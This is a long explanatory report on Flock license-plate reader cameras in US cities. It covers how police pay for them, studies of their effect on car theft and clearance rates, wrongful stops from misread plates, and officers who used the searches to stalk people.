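Flock responded to the Texas freeze by pausing payments from Dallas, Addison, New Braunfels and Johnson County for 90 days. Local officials said they would probably have shut the cameras down otherwise (Runnels, 2026, *Flock is keeping state-funded cameras on in Texas*). Some hoped Abbott would restore the money after the November election. Johnson County commissioner Rick Bailey thought it premature to shut the cameras down before then.

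The offer makes commercial sense for Flock. At $3,000 per camera per year, 90 days of service for 321 cameras is worth about $240,000, while a renewal would bring in four times that every year. Flock also avoids the expense of removing the cameras and perhaps reinstalling them. In Dallas, the 90 days run out at the end of December 2026, before the legislature meets.

Companies use free periods to win new customers too. A trial costs the city nothing, so the rules that send large purchases to a council often don't apply. EFF points out that residents may not know a trial is under way. Its current example is Denver, where police have been testing drones rather than plate readers, with one system from Flock and another from Skydio, which works with Axon. In Fall River, Massachusetts, police decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, but kept using it when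 the company provided it for free.

When a trial ends, the council may finally get a vote. By then the police can point to arrests they made with the cameras, and voting no means taking away equipment officers already use.

### Seized property and jail stores

Police can also pay with money from property they have seized. Under civil asset forfeiture, the government can take cash, cars or other property that it links to a crime, in many states without convicting the owner. Police often keep some of the proceeds. Ballard (2026), in *How to Fund a License Plate Reader (LPR) Program in 2026*, recommends using this money for a plate-reader program's first year, then moving the cost to the general fund.

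Ballard also points out that better vehicle intelligence can lead to more seizures, "which replenish the fund". Ballard means this as a selling point, but it is also the best reason for concern. A department that keeps what it seizes has a financial reason to look for cars worth stopping, and plate readers would help it find them. Ballard writes that many agencies pay this way but names none and gives no amounts, so the practice is hard to measure.

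Sheriffs can also pay for plate readers with profits from the jail commissary, the store where inmates buy snacks, soap and phone time. Sheriffs in Indiana, Missouri, South Dakota and Kansas have bought their first readers this way, according to Ballard, who recommends using commissary money partly because it needs fewer internal approvals. The sheriff is usually elected, but the county board that controls the rest of the budget may never vote on the purchase. Some vendors have covered the first year's cost and taken repayment from future commissary revenue, which comes from inmates and their families.

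Colorado Springs chose a more open method. In a public vote in November 2025, its council added a $20 fee to municipal court convictions to pay for police technology. But the fee now brings in money every year without the council having to weigh it against other needs in the budget.

### Police foundations and wealthy donors

A police foundation is a private charity that raises money for a police department. When it buys equipment directly, the purchase never appears in the city's budget and may not need a budget vote. Its records may also be private. The Atlanta Police Foundation resisted requests for its records until a local news group and a transparency group took it to court. According to EFF, a Georgia judge ruled that public-records law covers some of the foundation's work for the police.

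Individuals also give money. In San Francisco, the billionaire Chris Larsen donated $9.4 million for the police department's Real-Time Investigation Center, where staff combine data from the city's surveillance systems. Larsen had also backed a successful ballot measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for a year before the usual oversight applies. The gift supported the whole center, so it's impossible to say how much went to plate readers. San Francisco police also won $15.3 million of California's retail-theft money, which suggests that donors there add to public funding rather than replace it.

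As with a grant, a city that uses a gift to pay for a service with a yearly fee must eventually take over the bill, ask the donor again or give up the service.

### Neighborhoods, businesses and universities

Private customers pay for their own cameras. More than 200 homeowners' associations had installed Flock readers by March 2023, according to The Intercept (2023). These associations collect dues from residents and manage shared property such as roads and gates. For an association of 200 homes, two cameras at $3,000 each per year would cost each household $30 a year. The association's board can approve the cameras without asking the city, and the drivers they record, including visitors and delivery workers, have no vote. Public-records laws don't apply to the association.

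Flock also leases cameras to retailers, schools and property managers, according to *Flock Safety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. The company encourages police to recruit more such customers. Its *Not Sure How To Approach Local Businesses About Funding Flock Technology?* includes a ready-made letter for departments to send, inviting business owners to become a "community safety partner".

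Private customers who pay for cameras at their own gates or parking lots get a record of the cars that came in before a theft. If they connect the cameras to Flock's search network, police can also search the plate reads, including those from private roads where the city might never have put a camera.

Governments sometimes pay to link private security cameras with police plate readers. Los Angeles set aside up to $1.29 million of its state retail-theft grant for software that would combine video from the city's plate readers and businesses' security cameras. The grant would pay for police to watch the video, but shops and warehouses would still pay for their own cameras.

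Universities can have both roles, since many run their own police forces. William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, has Flock cameras. In March 2026 a local resident asked how the university shared its data, and its police chief, Don Butler, passed the question to Flock. A company vice president replied with talking points to copy and paste, which did not directly answer the question, according to Falayi. The university said it sometimes relies on Flock's expertise for technical questions. But the university, as the customer, decides whether to share its data, and the resident had no city council member to press for a better answer.

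### Does outside money avoid public scrutiny?

EFF urges cities to refuse grants, gifts and trials for surveillance equipment. It argues that outside money puts cameras on the street before the public has weighed the long-term cost or agreed on rules. Flock also makes the money easier to get. Police1's *Get Help With Grant Funding for Flock* offers departments free research and feedback on their applications. A police chief can then go to a council meeting with the cameras already chosen and the first bill paid.

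Supporters reply that grants let a city have equipment it couldn't otherwise afford. Temple, Texas, relied on the state for 84% of its Flock cameras, and a police analyst there said it would have far fewer without the grants. In a statement from the California Governor's Office (2025), the police chief of Newark credited the retail-theft grant with expanding the city's network. Flock also tells police to argue that the cameras pay for themselves, because one recovered vehicle can be worth more than a camera's annual cost. That argument overstates the financial benefit to the city, which still has to pay for the camera, since the car's value goes to its owner or insurer.

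Grants spare a city's own budget, but taxpayers fund most of them. The extra dollar on Texas insurance policies has raised about $81 million, and people in towns with no cameras paid it too.

Some outside money does go to a vote. Councils voted on the grants in Jackson and Fresno, and Los Angeles police needed the council's approval for theirs. *Dallas seeks more than $3M in public safety grants* (Cardona, 2026) reports that residents raised concerns about surveillance when the city sought the money in September 2026. A grant can also bring more checks than an ordinary purchase. Applicants for California's grants had to show that they had policies to protect privacy (BSCC, 2023), and Los Angeles had to produce quarterly reports, a financial audit and an outside evaluation costing up to $782,500.

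EFF has a stronger argument about the quality of the vote. A council that pays from its own budget has to decide whether cameras are worth more than, say, two extra officers. A council that turns down a grant usually can't spend the money on something else, so accepting is the easy choice. The harder decision comes a few years later, and the Texas freeze suggests that many councils would have bought fewer cameras at full price.

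State money can also put cameras in places where the local government doesn't want them. At a meeting in April 2026, the chair of the Texas grant agency, Miguel Rodriguez, suggested having the state police install cameras on state-owned land beside roads in cities that had rejected Flock. "And there's nothing that they can tell us," said Rodriguez, who is also Laredo's police chief.

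## Whether the cameras reduce or solve crime

Plate readers can benefit a city in four ways, which are often conflated in sales material and council debates. They deter crime if would-be thieves hold back for fear of being caught. They help recover stolen cars when an alert leads officers to one. They raise the clearance rate (the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by arrest) if they help police solve cases that would otherwise have stayed open. They can also save detectives time or strengthen the evidence in cases that police would have solved anyway.

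License-plate readers may help police recover stolen cars, arrest thieves and deter theft, but a city can get one of these benefits without the others. Police could find every stolen car within a day without any drop in thefts. If the readers deterred enough theft, arrests might fall because there would be fewer thieves to arrest. Carr points out in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that deterrence also depends on offenders noticing the extra risk. A thief who has never heard of plate readers can still be jailed because of one, which prevents him from stealing cars while he is there.

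To measure any of these benefits except plain assistance, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the cameras, using data from similar places or earlier years.

### Early trials on patrol cars

The two studies with the strongest designs are more than a decade old and tested readers on patrol cars. In both, researchers assigned the readers at random, so that the places with and without them would otherwise be alike on average.

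*License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial at 30 high-crime spots in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia. Officers with plate readers patrolled 15 of them. The trial found no detectable effect on car theft, but with only 30 spots it could easily have missed a modest one.

Taylor, Koper and Woods ran the other trial, in Mesa, and reported it in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012). Officers with readers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but theft did not fall. Flock Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a sales document, quotes only the favorable part of this result, that officers got three times as many hits on stolen cars and recovered twice as many. The Virginia researchers used the title "Efficiency Does Not Equal Effectiveness" for this problem in their full report, *License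 Plate Recognition Technology*.

More hits may not mean fewer thefts, partly because a stolen car's plate isn't on the hot list until the owner reports the theft. By a rough estimate, owners in Mesa reported only about a third of car thefts within three hours, and a car stolen overnight might go unnoticed until morning. Fixed cameras have the same problem, although detectives can search the stored reads once they have the report.

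In a further analysis from 2013, Koper, Taylor and Woods compared patrols that used readers with patrols that checked plates by hand. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, reports that in the weeks after the patrols, car theft and crimes against people fell where officers had checked plates by hand, but not where they had used readers. The trial could not establish why, but officers who had to look for suspicious cars themselves may have been more visible or more alert.

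### Charlotte, Buffalo and Atlantic City

The patrol trials are a poor guide to the networks cities buy now, because a fixed camera works all day and police can search its reads weeks later. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) studied nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. They tracked whether and how quickly detectives closed cases of car theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery.

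In a simple comparison, detectives got better at solving car thefts and robberies in the parts of Charlotte with the most plate readers. According to Reason Foundation, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once Koper and Lum accounted for differences between the cases. The number of plate readers in an area had almost no relationship to how many cases police solved. Charlotte also had a real-time crime center and many ordinary surveillance cameras, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to plate readers.

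In 2017, Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips evaluated Buffalo police roadblocks equipped with plate readers. Violent crime at those locations fell in a simple before-and-after comparison but rose in an analysis that adjusted for the seasons. Because the two methods gave opposite results, the safest conclusion is that the data can't show whether the roadblocks reduced violent crime.

Results were more encouraging in Atlantic City. *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime after the city expanded its network with the earlier trend. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. Police also solved a larger share of shootings, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

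Atlantic City had started a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, and the researchers had no comparison city. Most crimes were also falling nationally, but car theft wasn't. A national trend therefore can't explain why car theft fell in the city, but the other program could.

### The 2026 study of car theft

The largest study of fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers. They posted it on CrimRxiv, an online criminology archive. Tokson (2026) cites it in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* as evidence offered by the cameras' defenders.

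Flock gave Mourtgos and Adams the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera, between 2017 and 2023. They used monthly FBI data to compare crime in those agencies' areas with crime in areas where the police had no Flock cameras at the time. For example, if car theft fell by 15% in cities with new cameras and by 4% in similar cities without them, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a drop of roughly 11 percentage points.

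West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, a critique for the Institute for Justice, reports 3,108 agencies in the comparison group. The two criminologists report 1,800 agencies of similar population in their own summary for City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. Only 168 of the 216 Flock agencies had data from both before and after the cameras were installed. The median agency had six cameras after a month and 23 after a year.

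| Outcome in the first year | Estimated change | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Car thefts | 11% fewer | Thefts were already falling four months before the cameras |
| Car thefts relative to other property crime | 5.2% lower | A campaign against car theft could have the same effect |
| Arrest rate for car theft | 15.9% higher | The rise began three months before the cameras |
| Median time to recover a car, among those recovered | 0.28 days shorter | No improvement across all stolen cars |

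Police nationally cleared 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023. A 15.9% rise in arrests would bring that to 9.5%, or only about 13 more cleared cases for every 1,000 thefts.

West's main objection is that thefts were falling and arrests rising before the cameras went up. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this for arrests and list several possible causes, which the data cannot separate. If some agencies had pilot cameras or the recorded dates were wrong, the cameras may still have caused the improvement. But if police bought cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, the estimates partly measure the effect of that campaign.

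Mourtgos and Adams argue that the fall in theft lasted all year, whereas an effect of publicity would have faded, so the cameras probably caused it. This weakens the publicity explanation, but a year-long police campaign could also have caused the fall.

The 11% figure depends on how the agencies are weighted, too. West notes in Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) that it appears only when agencies with more car theft are given more weight. There is no statistically significant change when agencies are counted equally or weighted by population. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) presents the same pattern as a benefit, saying the cameras help most where theft is worst. That's plausible, since a camera on a road with few stolen cars has little to detect. But unusually high theft often falls back without any new policy, and the pandemic and a social-media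 craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais made theft rise and fall sharply at different times in different cities.

The 5.2% estimate is more convincing. It compares car theft with other property crime in the same places, which removes the effect of anything that lowered both, and West agrees that the two groups of agencies had fairly similar trends on this measure before the cameras. The 11% and 5.2% estimates together imply that other property crime fell by about 6% in the camera cities, although Mourtgos and Adams found no statistically significant drop. This arithmetic is rough because the two estimates may weight agencies differently, but it suggests that something besides the cameras may account for about half of the 11%.

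Flock says it did not fund the research or shape the results, and the crime figures came from the FBI. West's employer is suing Norfolk over its cameras. Neither side's interests are a reason to dismiss the early trends, which Mourtgos and Adams reported themselves.

### Before-and-after figures from single cities

Cities and companies usually cite a simple before-and-after comparison showing that crime fell once the cameras arrived. In San Francisco, one of the most impressive examples, car thefts fell by almost 59% between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026, and break-ins fell by more than 82%, according to an NPR Planet Money analysis quoted in Slashdot's *San Francisco's Car Crime Has Plunged. How Much Credit Does Flock Deserve?* (2026).

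The sharp fall in San Francisco's car break-ins began in September 2023, when police and prosecutors started targeting organized crews and the people who bought their stolen goods. GrowSF, a local political group, credits that operation in its analysis *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026). Police were still hoping to add plate readers at the time, according to the chief's remarks in City of San Francisco's *Increased enforcement against car break-ins leads to significant decrease citywide*. Thefts from vehicles also fell 37% across California between 2022 and 2025, compared with 78% in San Francisco. The cameras can't have started the decline, though they may have helped keep crime down later.

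The Frontier reported that car thefts in Tulsa began falling before the police installed the cameras in 2022. Violent crime dipped afterward, then returned to about its old level.

In other places, the result depends on which months the company picks. Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) checked four of Flock's favorite examples. In San Marino, a wealthy town near Los Angeles, home burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021. Flock installed its cameras between those periods and advertised a 70% drop in all crime. Over a longer period, burglaries rose from 60 in 2019 to 63 in 2023. The town's police chief said the 70% claim was inaccurate.

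Flock also advertised a 43% fall in crime in a neighborhood of Dayton, Ohio. That figure covered 2018 to 2020, but the cameras went up only in March 2020, and the drop from 2019 to 2020 was 28%. In Fort Worth, Texas, the company promoted a 22% decline in violent crime in one neighborhood, while serious crime across the city rose 5% between 2021 and 2023. A Flock spokesman attributed the rise to the pandemic and the unrest that followed. Those may explain the rise, but the pandemic could just as easily explain the drops that Flock advertised.

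These reversals don't prove that the cameras failed, either, because burglary in San Marino might have risen further without them. The same caution applies to Atlanta. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reports that clearance rates there have barely changed despite an eightfold increase in the cameras connected to the police network. Many of those are ordinary video cameras rather than plate readers.

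Police in Eugene, Oregon, reported recovering stolen cars in an average of 15.3 hours while the readers were in use, compared with nearly 50 hours in 2024, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). The department called this 30% faster, but the figures imply a cut of about 69%. The 30% is probably the new time as a share of the old one. The reduction is far larger than the roughly seven hours that Mourtgos and Adams found, but without a comparison city, it is unclear how much of it came from the cameras. A median would also be more reliable, because a few cars found after weeks can change an average a lot.

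### Flock's claim to help solve 10% of crime

In February 2024, Flock announced that its technology helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, about 700,000 crimes a year. Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?* describes the method. Between April and June 2023, the company asked its police customers how many crimes they had solved with its help. After removing minor offenses and poor data, it had usable answers from 123 agencies. It then used regression, which relates an outcome to several factors at once, to find which factors were associated with a higher rate of Flock-assisted clearances, and extrapolated to all its customers.

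Police1 reported that the analysis also linked each additional camera per officer to a 9.1% higher clearance rate. For a department with 100 officers, an increase of one camera per officer means 100 more cameras. The link is only a correlation, and a suburb that can afford a camera for every officer probably has other advantages in solving crime, such as fewer cases per detective.

Six criminal-justice academics told Forbes that the study and the marketing based on it were flawed. Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia law professor, doubted that the paper would pass peer review. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas, objected that Flock's customers are not a random sample and compared the method to predicting an election by asking one's friends.

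A more damaging criticism came from Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of two academics whose names lent the paper credibility. "I personally would have done things much differently," he told Koebler (2024) in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Nhan had found police records too varied and incomplete for any meaningful statistical analysis, so he was turning to interviews. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* reports that he and his colleague joined late. IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media* notes that the paper listed two Flock employees as its authors and thanked the academics as consultants.

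Flock defended its local examples to Forbes as illustrations of how different communities use the cameras, and cited its paper *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) as further evidence that the cameras work. The company had told Nhan that the data was a "starting point" for more research, yet the paper was still on its website in October 2026 with the 10% claim unchanged.

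Flock's newer numbers are inconsistent with its 2024 claim. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the company assisted in 20% of the cases its customers cleared in 2025, and that those customers handle a little over 40% of the country's crime. If they clear cases at about the national rate, Flock assisted in roughly 8% of all cleared cases. Most reported crimes go unsolved, as the company notes, so this is less than 4% of reported crimes, well under half of the 2024 figure, even though Flock has grown since then.

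The 20% figure has problems too. It rests on estimates from 307 agencies, many of which do not formally track these outcomes, and it covers Flock's drones and gunshot detectors as well as its plate readers. Flock used FBI data to give large departments more weight, but weighting does not correct inaccurate estimates. It also checked that the surveyed agencies resembled its other customers in population. But police who like a product may be more willing to fill in the company's survey, and comparing populations would not reveal that bias.

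### Why a count of solved cases can't show an effect

Even a perfect count of the cases in which police used the cameras would not measure how many additional cases the cameras helped solve. Suppose detectives solve 100 cases in a year and search the plate database in 60 of them. Flock could accurately report that it assisted in 60 cases. If the detectives would have solved 95 of the 100 without the cameras, the cameras added five. The count would still be 60 if the cameras had added none, and it would rise as officers searched more often, whether or not they solved more cases.

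In Flock's survey, 42% of agencies said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable improvement in the overall recovery of stolen cars. They suggest that most recovered cars turn up because the owner finds them or someone abandons or crashes them, and such a car may pass several cameras first. The survey covers a later year than the study, but both results could be right, since police can use a camera to find a car that would soon have turned up anyway.

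Flock estimates that it helps locate about 10,000 missing people a year. Some of them surely owe their lives to an alert, but others would have come home or answered the phone without one, and the total doesn't show how many are in each group.

Individual cases do show that the cameras are sometimes decisive. In the New Hampshire shooting, police had no suspect until a plate read led them to one. San Marino's chief also valued the cameras for ruling out false leads, which clearance rates don't measure. A police lieutenant in Lexington, Kentucky, told Forbes that he did not expect a demonstrable effect on crime but thought detectives would solve cases faster. His department can't check whether they do, because it doesn't record how long it takes to identify a suspect.

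### The cost of one more cleared case

Lexington was paying $236,000 a year for 100 Flock cameras when Forbes reported on the city. A city with 1,000 car thefts a year that clears 8.2% of them, the national rate, clears 82. If it paid what Lexington did and the cameras raised its clearance rate by 15.9%, it would clear 13 more, at about $18,100 each. The cost per additional case would be higher if the cameras caused only part of that increase.

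| Share of the increase caused by the cameras | Extra thefts cleared per year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.0 | $18,100 |
| Half | 6.5 | $36,200 |
| A quarter | 3.3 | $72,400 |
| None | 0 | No amount would buy one |

By contrast, if police had searched the cameras in half of the 95 cleared cases and counted each one as a success, the cost would appear to be about $5,000.

The estimate understates the cost of the cameras because it leaves out the work of officers and detectives who respond to alerts and run searches. It also omits the benefit of any burglaries, robberies or shootings the cameras help solve. Someone who thinks the cameras matter mostly for murder investigations will find the table unfair, and the available studies don't allow an estimate of that benefit.

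The calculation also assumes that the number of thefts stays the same. If the cameras prevented 11% of them, the city would have 890 thefts and would clear about 85, only three more than before. Judged by clearances, the return would look poor, even though the cameras had prevented 110 thefts. They would cost about $2,100 per theft prevented, or $4,500 if the true effect is 5.2%. Even the higher figure could be worth paying, because a theft often costs the victim more than that. A council deciding whether to buy the cameras should therefore give more weight to deterrence than to arrests.

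### Which crimes are affected, and whether they move

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is strongest for car theft, where one would expect an effect because the stolen car carries the plate. Neither randomized patrol trial found a reduction, but the 2026 study and the Atlantic City evaluation both found that car theft fell after police installed or expanded fixed networks. A reduction of around 5% in the first year seems a reasonable guess, though there is a real possibility that the effect is zero.

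The evidence for other crimes is weaker. Mourtgos and Adams found no significant change in other property crime and did not examine violence. Koper and Lum found apparent gains in robbery cases, but these disappeared under closer analysis. The drop in shootings in Atlantic City coincided with the other program. Rare crimes are also harder to study. If cameras helped a city with ten murders a year solve two more, the benefit would be large, but no statistical test would distinguish it from luck.

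Crime may also move elsewhere. In Mesa, drug crime fell on routes that officers had patrolled with plate readers and rose by a similar amount on routes where they had checked plates by hand, which suggests that some of it moved. Car thieves could likewise respond to fixed cameras by stealing in the next town.

A study that compares whole police agencies can miss car thefts that move from one city to another. If ten thefts move from a city with cameras to a neighbor without them, the city reports ten fewer, but the total for the area hasn't changed. If the neighbor is in the comparison group, the gap between the two grows by 20. With thousands of comparison agencies, one neighbor would hardly change the national estimate, but that neighbor would still have ten more thefts. A city council might accept that trade. A state that funds the cameras, as Texas and California have done, would be paying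 to move thefts from one group of its taxpayers to another.

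## Wrongful stops and misuse by officers

A council that compares the cameras' benefits with their annual fee leaves out the harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Police stop innocent drivers when a camera misreads a plate, or when the hot list is wrong or out of date. Officers misuse the network by looking up people they have no professional reason to follow. Better cameras would reduce misreads, but they would not fix a bad hot list and would make it easier for an officer to stalk someone.

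### Misread plates

In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on the license plate of Brandon Upchurch's truck as a 2, and police pulled him over on suspicion of driving a stolen vehicle. An officer set a police dog on him as he got out. The bites left him unable to work as a forklift driver, and he lost his job and then his home, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law filed in support of the two drivers suing Norfolk.

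Flock has put its accuracy at anywhere from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. IPVM, a firm that tests security equipment, measured a 10% error rate for one Flock model in 2021. Flock disputes the test, but one of its representatives told the Coralville, Iowa, city council in September 2025 that plate recognition was "about 90%".

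The share of alerts that are wrong is a better measure of the danger to drivers than the number of misreads, because a misread leads to a stop only if the wrong characters happen to match a wanted plate. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) calculates that at 93% accuracy, the network would make well over a billion bad readings a month. The arithmetic is right, but the total exaggerates the danger.

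Few departments publish the share of alerts that are misreads. In Roseville, California, the cameras sent 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles over two years, and 1,011 of them (71%) were misreads, according to the Roseville Police Department. The department says its checks kept officers from acting on any of the misreads. TechSpot reports that Flock blamed the city's unusual camera setup.

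*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) gives a much lower figure of fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but this counts only the errors that people reported. At that rate, it would take more than 112 million alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads. Flock retrains its software every week, so its cameras may well have improved since Roseville's alerts in 2023 and 2024, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

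### Why accurate cameras can send many false alerts

Wanted cars are rare, so even a low rate of false matches can make a large share of alerts wrong. Suppose a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads, 200 of them of wanted cars, and the system catches all 200. If one in 10,000 of the other reads falsely matches the hot list, the system also sends about 100 false alerts. Officers then get about 300 alerts, and about a third of them are wrong.

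The share of wrong alerts depends on how many wanted cars pass the cameras as well as on the cameras' accuracy. In a quiet suburb where only 41 reads in a million are of wanted cars, the same cameras would send about 141 alerts per million reads, and 71% would be wrong. Roseville's poor result could partly reflect having few wanted cars. If false matches fell to one in 100,000 reads, only about 5% of the alerts in the original example would be wrong. These are round numbers rather than measurements, but the share of wrong alerts depends only on the ratio of false matches to real ones.

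### Wrong and outdated hot lists

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged their car as stolen. Officers handcuffed some of the girls. The family settled for $1.9 million in 2024. Aurora police said at the time that the characters matched the plate of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, although the Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread. Officers would have seen the mistake if they had checked the issuing state or the type of vehicle stolen. Langley writes that Flock's system compares the issuing state as well as the characters before it sends an alert.

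An outdated list can cause a stop even when the camera and the officer read the plate correctly. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell twice in one week with guns drawn because an alert linked her car to a Milwaukee homicide. Milwaukee police said a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*.

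The Los Angeles police inspector general found that in August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches, then found that the cars weren't stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people*. That is more than two a day. These errors were very rare relative to the cameras' 210.5 million reads in those two months, but even perfect cameras wouldn't have prevented them, because the plates had been matched correctly.

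Officers also put the wrong plates on the list. In three Colorado cases, police repeatedly pulled over drivers whose plates officers had entered by mistake. Some officers enter several variations of a wanted plate to allow for misreads, which can add an innocent driver's plate to the list.

The Institute for Justice found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published its errors. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that began with a Flock alert. This is more worrying than a third of all alerts being wrong, because officers had already decided to act on these. The village ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

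### What a check before the stop can catch

Officers can catch most misreads by checking the photograph and then the car's own plate, but the photograph isn't always clear. In 2009, a reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, and the picture, taken in the dark, was too blurry to read. Department policy required officers to confirm the plate, but several surrounded her at gunpoint without doing so. In 2014, a federal appeals court refused to rule for the officers without a trial, reasoning that an unconfirmed alert could not justify the stop.

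An officer can also ask a dispatcher to check the plate against current police records. This can show that the owner has already recovered the car and the plate reader is using an outdated list. But if nobody has corrected the original record, the dispatcher will find the same mistake. In Jackson Township, Ohio, police detained Michael Smith over a missing child whom Cleveland police had already found in a hospital. Cleveland police had closed the case without removing Smith's plate from the database, so only a call to their department would have been certain to clear him.

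Police records sometimes can't clear an innocent driver. In June 2026, Nebraska police stopped the automotive journalist Tim Esterdahl after a plate misread while he was driving a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer. The stop lasted 90 minutes because the police database couldn't verify the vehicle's identification number, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). Esterdahl thought the officer had done what he was supposed to do. That same month, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, mistook another journalist's Range Rover for a stolen car, according to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. The two cases suggest that misreads may cluster on unusual plates, so the same driver could face the same error repeatedly.

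Checking the plate also doesn't establish that the driver committed a crime. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and found one by searching Flock for that description. It was a different car, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, but a passenger in it spent nearly a month in jail. He is suing, and argues that police should have known from the timestamp on the Flock record that they had the wrong car, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026).

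By July 2026 the Institute for Justice had found at least 27 wrongful stops and arrests involving fixed cameras since 2018. Machine errors caused about a third of them, and human errors the rest. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two thirds of the cases. Short, polite stops rarely make the news, so the total is almost certainly too low, and the share involving guns is probably higher than it is among all wrongful stops.

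### Officers who track partners and strangers

In a historical query, an officer can type in any plate, including a former partner's.

By August 2026, authorities had accused at least 50 law-enforcement officers of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes or charged them with doing so, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators said officers had tracked wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Most of the known targets across all the cases were women. Officers used Flock in 46 of the 50 cases.

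The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, would text his former girlfriend, who lived in nearby Jefferson, about her grocery trips or doctor's appointments, sometimes within minutes. She bought a hidden-camera detector and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for trackers. In July 2024 he told her he had used a Flock camera, but claimed it was a single lapse. Search logs later showed that he had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. A judge denied her request for a restraining order for lack of evidence.

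Her difficulty was typical, because the best evidence of the stalking is in the police department's own records. The cases below come from the Post and from the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026).

| Officer | Searches | How the case came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chief, Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | The woman's complaint | Resignation and criminal charges; he died before trial |
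| Officer, Milwaukee | Nearly 180 | The targets looked up their plates on a website of search logs | Resignation |
| Deputy, Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters saw a pattern in the search logs | Arrest |
| Deputy, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | A reporter's question to the sheriff | Firing |
| Officer, Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days | An audit | Firing |
| Officer, Revere, Massachusetts | Not reported | The woman's complaint | Temporary unpaid suspension |
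| Sheriff, Jerome County, Idaho | Hundreds | A prosecutor's complaint | No charges; he left office early |

According to the Institute for Justice, most of the cases surfaced because victims reported the officer, and internal investigations uncovered only a few. This was especially true before 2026, when departments began adopting better auditing software.

Punishment depends heavily on the state and on what else the officer did. A former California deputy received six years in prison, but a jury had convicted him on ten charges, including stalking, and prosecutors said he had also hidden a camera in a bathroom. A Florida officer who had tracked his girlfriend got five years of probation and a $618 fine. Idaho's attorney general said he couldn't prosecute a sheriff because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime there. At least eight states have made such misuse a separate crime.

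Officers sometimes misuse the system to help other people. Police in San Jose fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic-violence victim for her abuser. The Citizen reports that an officer in Charlotte ran a plate for a drug dealer, and that the car belonged to an undercover officer.

David Ulevitch, a partner at the Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, told The Washington Post that the number of cases was "infinitesimally small" and the issue "truly a nonissue". Flock has about 140,000 active users a month, so 50 officers would be one in 2,800, but that figure counts only the officers who were caught. Misuse is easy to hide when nobody reads the reasons officers give for their searches. One Norfolk officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

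That database, the broadest list available, held 279 incidents by December 2026. They include wrongful stops, departments' data-handling failures and a disputed abortion search, so the total isn't a count of corrupt officers.

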